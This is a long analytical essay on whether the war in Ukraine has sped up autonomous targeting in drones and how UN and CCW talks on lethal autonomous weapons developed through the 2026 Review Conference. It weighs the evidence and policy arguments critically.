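Beskrestnov also gave the highest figure for an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, saying in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). At that pace Russia would use up to 1,500 a month, but the figure counts drones flown, not attacks in which software chose the target. Two months earlier Bondar had told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call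 the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. She has since changed her assessment, and in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) she concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U. She infers this from the drones' lack of communication parts, their onboard computer and their behaviour, which includes picking targets and using painted markings to stay in groups. The behaviour seems to me the weakest of these clues, because a witness who sees a drone turn towards a truck can't tell whether the software found the truck or was looking for that spot all along.

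The earliest claimed case has the weakest evidence. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a trial near the front in 2024. He said ten quadcopters had switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones sent back no video. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The conclusion that the quadcopters killed them rests on that discovery, but the soldiers could have died from other causes. Kokhanovskyy was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones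 to kill Russian soldiers*, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against autonomous targeting. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that it is unlikely to. If the story is true, it matters more than the other two cases for a ban on targeting people, because these drones were attacking soldiers.

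Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. The official position is consistent with his account only if testing a weapon against the enemy does not count as fielding it.

Most of the developers, soldiers and analysts who spoke to Euromaidan Press thought that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. One, a drone developer who uses the name Walrus, said that both sides already have the capability but don't use it widely. They differ partly over what "exist" means, since another developer, "Jack", was talking about machines that work reliably and in large numbers, which nobody has reported. The Associated Press reached a similar estimate of scale in November 2026. Activists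 said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in "some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The first premise therefore holds in a modest form, because autonomous targeting is in use in Ukraine, probably on both sides, but only in trials and short production runs. In the best-documented case, people chose the place.

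### The pilots over Kherson

Russian drone crews in Kherson have chased civilians who were walking, cycling or driving. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that these attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. Human pilots flew the drones, so the attacks are not evidence for the argument's first premise.

They do show that a human decision does not protect civilians if the human wants to kill them. Software trained to find only tanks would have ignored the cyclists, which is a point in favour of autonomy, but an army that wants to terrorise a city could train the software to find cyclists and would then need far fewer pilots. Such an army would also be harder to prosecute. The commission drew on drone videos that Russian channels had posted online, but Mako points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no video feed or operator logs.

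### Only a software change?

Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots told *WIRED* in 2023 that removing the human from these drones is only a software change. She is largely correct about drones that already carry the right equipment. Ukrainian firms sell small recognition and guidance modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fit many types of drone. Once a module can find a vehicle and steer the drone into it, removing the step where a person approves the attack is easy. But only about one Ukrainian drone in 200 is known to have had AI guidance in 2024, and the rest would have needed new hardware. Her claim applies to more drones as the armies buy more modules.

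Making autonomous targeting reliable is much harder. Jack told Euromaidan Press that detection fails quickly when a target covers only a few pixels, and that good thermal cameras are expensive, which matters for a drone that flies only once. Snow can cause errors in a model that was not trained on it. After Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025, when drones attacked Russian air bases, Russian crews put paint and tyres on their planes to make them look unfamiliar. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes navigation systems for Ukraine, said that image matching is one piece among "35 other things that need to work well".

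These difficulties mostly affect building a weapon that hits the right target. It is much easier to build one that simply hits something, which is enough for an army that does not care what it hits or is sure everyone in the area is an enemy. Kokhanovskyy described his quadcopters in those terms, and the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia couldn't get around a building. Connolly's warning therefore applies most strongly to the crudest weapons, which are also the most likely to kill civilians by mistake.

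### How the war speeds things up

A pilot steers a small drone by radio, and a jammer near the target can block the signal just before impact. Jamming spread as drones became the main weapon of the war. Drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties, by Kirichenko's figures. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian drone operators. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhiy Kupriienko, told Reuters that human pilots struggle to run more than five drones at once. Software that completes the attack gets past the jamming and lets a less experienced soldier carry it out. Units that have the software therefore lose fewer drones, and other units want it too.

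Ukrainian sources reported in December 2024 that Russia had also begun to put AI on its Shahed drones, according to Bondar in *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. Ukrainian engineers encrypt their software because a rival can reproduce the hardware within weeks. But Russia may not need to copy very much, because the two armies buy many of the same parts. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar traced in Russian drones came from American companies, mostly as ordinary commercial electronics.

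Foreign companies take part because Ukraine gives them data and testing that no test range can provide. Hipp's firm has collected data from Russian Zala drones, and Vermeer's navigation has to work under real jamming. A combat record should also make a product easier to sell to other armies, though this does not show that any exports have taken place.

Jamming does not have to lead to autonomy, because both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and keeps the pilot in control. Russia has produced these in large numbers. The cable has drawbacks and does not ease the shortage of pilots, which may turn out to be a stronger pressure towards autonomy than jamming. By autumn 2026 the trend was clearly towards more AI. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reported growing use of drones that use AI and discussed decoy targets as a defence,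 since jamming may be losing its effect. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

### Without the war

The years before the invasion give some idea of how autonomous weapons would have developed without it. Israel had sold the radar-hunting Harpy since the 1990s. The US Defense Department issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and in 2016 it released 103 small drones from fighter jets to test how they flew as a swarm. Nvidia designed the Jetson Orin for robots and computer vision and would have had customers for it without the war. Ukrainian developers also rely heavily on open-source vision software. An army that wanted a crude autonomous drone could probably have built one by the mid-2020s in peacetime.

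Without the war, developers would probably have built fewer autonomous weapons, and at a higher price. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) notes that the first years of the war saw surprisingly little high-tech fighting, which suggests that autonomy came out of the long contest between drones and jammers, not out of anyone's plan for the invasion. That contest gave developers huge amounts of combat footage, an enemy that kept changing its methods, and customers who would accept a cheap system that often failed. Western peacetime procurement offers very little of this, and Mako describes American programmes that build legal limits into their aircraft from the start.

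I therefore accept the second premise for terminal guidance, which the war has probably made cheap and common years earlier than it would otherwise have been. The case is weaker for machines that choose their own targets. Both sides had strong reasons to remove the human operator during more than four years of full-scale war, but by late 2026 the public evidence still consisted of a few reported strikes and one drone type that probably works this way. The main obstacle is that these weapons are still unreliable.

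## The argument in the General Assembly and the Geneva talks

The war in Ukraine has featured little in the UN's formal work on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them, 78/241, on 22 December 2023, almost two years into the full-scale invasion. The text does not mention Ukraine or any other war. The vote was 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions, and Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against.

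This resolution stressed that states urgently needed to address the problems these weapons raise, and it requested a report from the Secretary-General on governments' views. It did not call for a treaty, though some press reports have said it did. They may have confused it with an appeal that Guterres and Spoljaric had made eleven weeks earlier, which did call for one. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, says the appeal asked states to finish negotiating the treaty by 2026. The Associated Press report on ABC News treats 2026 as the deadline for *starting* negotiations, which would have been far easier to meet, but states missed the deadline on either reading.

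Guterres published his report in the summer of 2024. Most of its 179 pages, which WFUNA (2025) reprinted for students, are the replies he received. In his own part of the report, he covered potential benefits as well as dangers, warned that time for preventive action was running out, and repeated the 2026 deadline.

The second resolution, 79/62, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. It did not name a war either, and it set up two days of informal consultations in New York rather than negotiations. The consultations, held in May 2025, covered law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Guterres called machines that kill without human control "morally repugnant" and restated his deadline, as the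 radio station WZDM reported.

In November 2025 the First Committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5. It urged the parties to the CCW to complete the GGE's work with a view to future negotiations. The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, joined Russia in voting against this one. The change of administration in Washington is a more likely explanation than anything that happened in Ukraine.

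### Three years of the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Chair, in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a briefing that the Dutch government published. The formula let governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one work on the same document without either side having to concede what it would become. The Chair introduced the rolling text at the group's second session in 2024, and delegates spent the next two years arguing over its wording.

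Treaty supporters then began to say that the text was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil said so on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025. That November, the CCW's parties skipped the general debate at their annual meeting and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

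In den Bosch opened the final session on 31 August 2026 by asking delegates for an agreed report, "[n]othing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026). On the last day, American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt that they would get one (Le Poidevin, 2026). They reached agreement early the next morning.

Treaty supporters had to give up a lot of the text to get there. Ireland regretted the loss of language on predictability, reliability and traceability, on ethics, and on legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. The Red Cross regretted that the report contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript of 8 September. Austria didn't name them, but the *Washington Post*, citing three sources and documents it had seen, reported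 that American and Russian negotiators had taken out a number of safeguards. NV summarised the story in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

The requirement for legal reviews after modification would have mattered a great deal in a war like the one in Ukraine, where developers keep changing their software. A drone that passed a review in spring may recognise different things by autumn.

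The report did keep a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement for control and human judgement, and the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine. It recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

### What governments wanted from the Review Conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations to produce a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. The Red Cross argued that the GGE had done its job and that another round of discussion made no sense.

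Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States went further in a working paper of 4 November, which proposed five more years of work towards a nonbinding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). In its reply to Guterres two years earlier, the U.S. government had written that the GGE's mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", but had not promised that the instrument would be binding.

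The positions of Britain, France and Germany are less clear. The *Guardian* listed all three among the countries that resisted new law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. In their statements of 8 September, they neither rejected a treaty nor asked for one. France went furthest, saying that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", but added that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany hoped to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument". Britain wanted a mandate that built on the GGE's results and preserved the consensus. These statements are compatible with the *Guardian*'s account, since a government can be willing to negotiate an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

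Ukraine's position is even less clear. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* listed it among European and NATO states that had expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The list doesn't show whether Ukraine wanted a protocol or was only willing to accept one. Ukraine did not speak when the conference's preparatory committee spent the morning of 8 September on autonomous weapons. Willingness to accept a protocol would fit Zelensky's call for regulation and Kyiv's official line that it does not field such weapons. It would also require little of Ukraine, because the CCW cannot adopt a protocol unless Russia agrees to the text.

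### The Review Conference

On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In the United Nations transcript of 7 September, Russia's delegate had already complained that observers abused CCW meetings in 2022 and 2023 to make "politicized" accusations against member states. The delegate did not say what the accusations were, but those were the first two years of the full-scale invasion, so many of them presumably concerned Ukraine. If so, the war affected the talks by giving Russia a procedural grievance, which it then used to hold up the rest of the talks.

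The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran until nearly five the next morning. The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on LAWS by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward, as quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss description is fair but incomplete. The old mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself, but any party can still refuse the result, and voluntary guidelines would satisfy the wording. The United States did not get everything it wanted either, since it had asked for five years and a commitment that the instrument would be nonbinding.

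Most campaigners blamed Russia first. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had been filibustering in bad faith, while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. But the Swiss report that Ziegler quotes lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Even if Russia had given way, the seven countries would still have needed American consent.

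Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could look half empty. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, reacted most strongly. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he said that such weapons "are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". The petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia gives some support to the claim about civilians, although people chose the place. The statement offers no evidence that the weapons are spreading to bad actors.

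### Whether the war changed anyone's position

The number of states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text gives a rough test. It was 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, helped by a statement from the African parties, and four more joined in September. So 72 of the 76 were ready before the Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July. Earlier events in Ukraine may have influenced some of the 72, but nothing in the timing suggests it. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, also emphasised the African states when it explained the March increase.

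Delegations did not cite the war in Ukraine in public either, and no speaker mentioned it on 8 September. Several made the argument in a general form. Ireland said that autonomous weapons were "increasingly employed on the battlefield", and Brazil told the Review Conference that they were "already in use". *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives a version of the acceleration argument, attributing the spread of these weapons to the growing number of conflicts and an arms race. When a delegation did name a war, it was Gaza. Palestine told the preparatory committee that armies tested new weapons on populations of the Global South, including Palestinians, before companies sold them as "battle-tested".

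Diplomats may have avoided Ukraine for tactical reasons. Anyone who wants Russia's consent has a motive not to mention its invasion, and treaty supporters in Europe may not want to criticise Kyiv's drones, so their silence doesn't prove that the war had no influence on them. According to bdnews24 (2026), in den Bosch told Reuters in March that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited. The same article listed Ukraine first among the conflicts in which AI-assisted weapons were causing concern.

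Some governments drew the opposite conclusion from military experience. The United States argued in a working paper that states' use of autonomy shows it can "reduce the risks to civilians". Both the United States and the critics treat what armies already do as evidence for the rules they want. But the American claim concerns "autonomy in weapon systems" in general, so better aim from terminal guidance could support it without showing whether software that chooses its own targets reduces those risks. India told the committee that states live in "different security realities" and asked for a framework that did not stigmatise new technology.

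### The case against a treaty

Most opponents of new restrictions begin with existing law. Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans control its weapons. The United States said nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. The opponents are right that the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, however a weapon selects its targets, and an army that ignores this rule would probably ignore a new treaty too. But existing law does not specify how long a drone may search, over how large an area, or whether it may target people at all. Austria worries that each government will answer these questions differently.

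A second objection to a treaty is that rivals would cheat or stay out. In 2023 the US State Department feared that a treaty would hold back only "those countries that actually comply", in the words of Breaking Defense (2023). Singapore said more gently in September 2026 that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons.

In its guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024) replies that states agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War. These precedents are weaker than they look, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted those treaties, while neither the United States nor Russia wants one on autonomous weapons. The Soviet Union also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention. The better reply is that most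 other countries kept to the convention anyway, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain many armies even if it did not restrain Russia's.

The United States also argues that governments can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster than a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. That seems more realistic for governments that already agree than for a group that includes Russia. Voluntary rules also have a poor record. The GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but they did not prevent the trials and strikes in Ukraine.

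Alexander Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks that "treaty or no treaty" is a false choice. If he is right, governments can agree on testing, training or limits on use without waiting for a treaty. Several treaty supporters already accept this. Norway wants a mandate that allows prohibitions, regulations and practical guidelines together, and Switzerland is open to a mix of binding and political commitments.

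Campaigners can reply that a government that dislikes limits will use voluntary measures to put off binding ones. Voluntary measures may also be no easier to agree on. In September, the language on reliability, traceability and reviews was cut from the GGE's report, even though the report bound nobody. The states that objected seem to have disliked the content of the rules as well as their legal form.

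### Article 8 and other forums

The CCW itself allows talks to start over Russia's objection. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the Secretary-General must call a conference and invite all states. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, fewer than the 70 that say they are ready to negotiate on the GGE's text. Panama asked the preparatory committee to explore this route, which also appears in an options paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Palestine proposed it as the fallback if the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations.

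The 70 parties have said that they would like to negotiate, but that doesn't commit them to forcing a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto over the final text. An Article 8 conference would at least admit countries that have not joined the CCW. Several of them were excluded in November, which led the Egyptian delegation to shout at the chair.

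The Future of Life Institute wants to take the issue out of the CCW. In a statement, Tegmark urges frustrated states to take it "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the General Assembly. According to the Institute's guide, 66 UN members are outside the CCW. A process in New York could include them, but some treaty supporters oppose the move. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the subject out of the convention. Brazil, speaking for 47 countries that month, also called for negotiations "within the CCW". It added a few days later that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed", but did not say how long it would wait.
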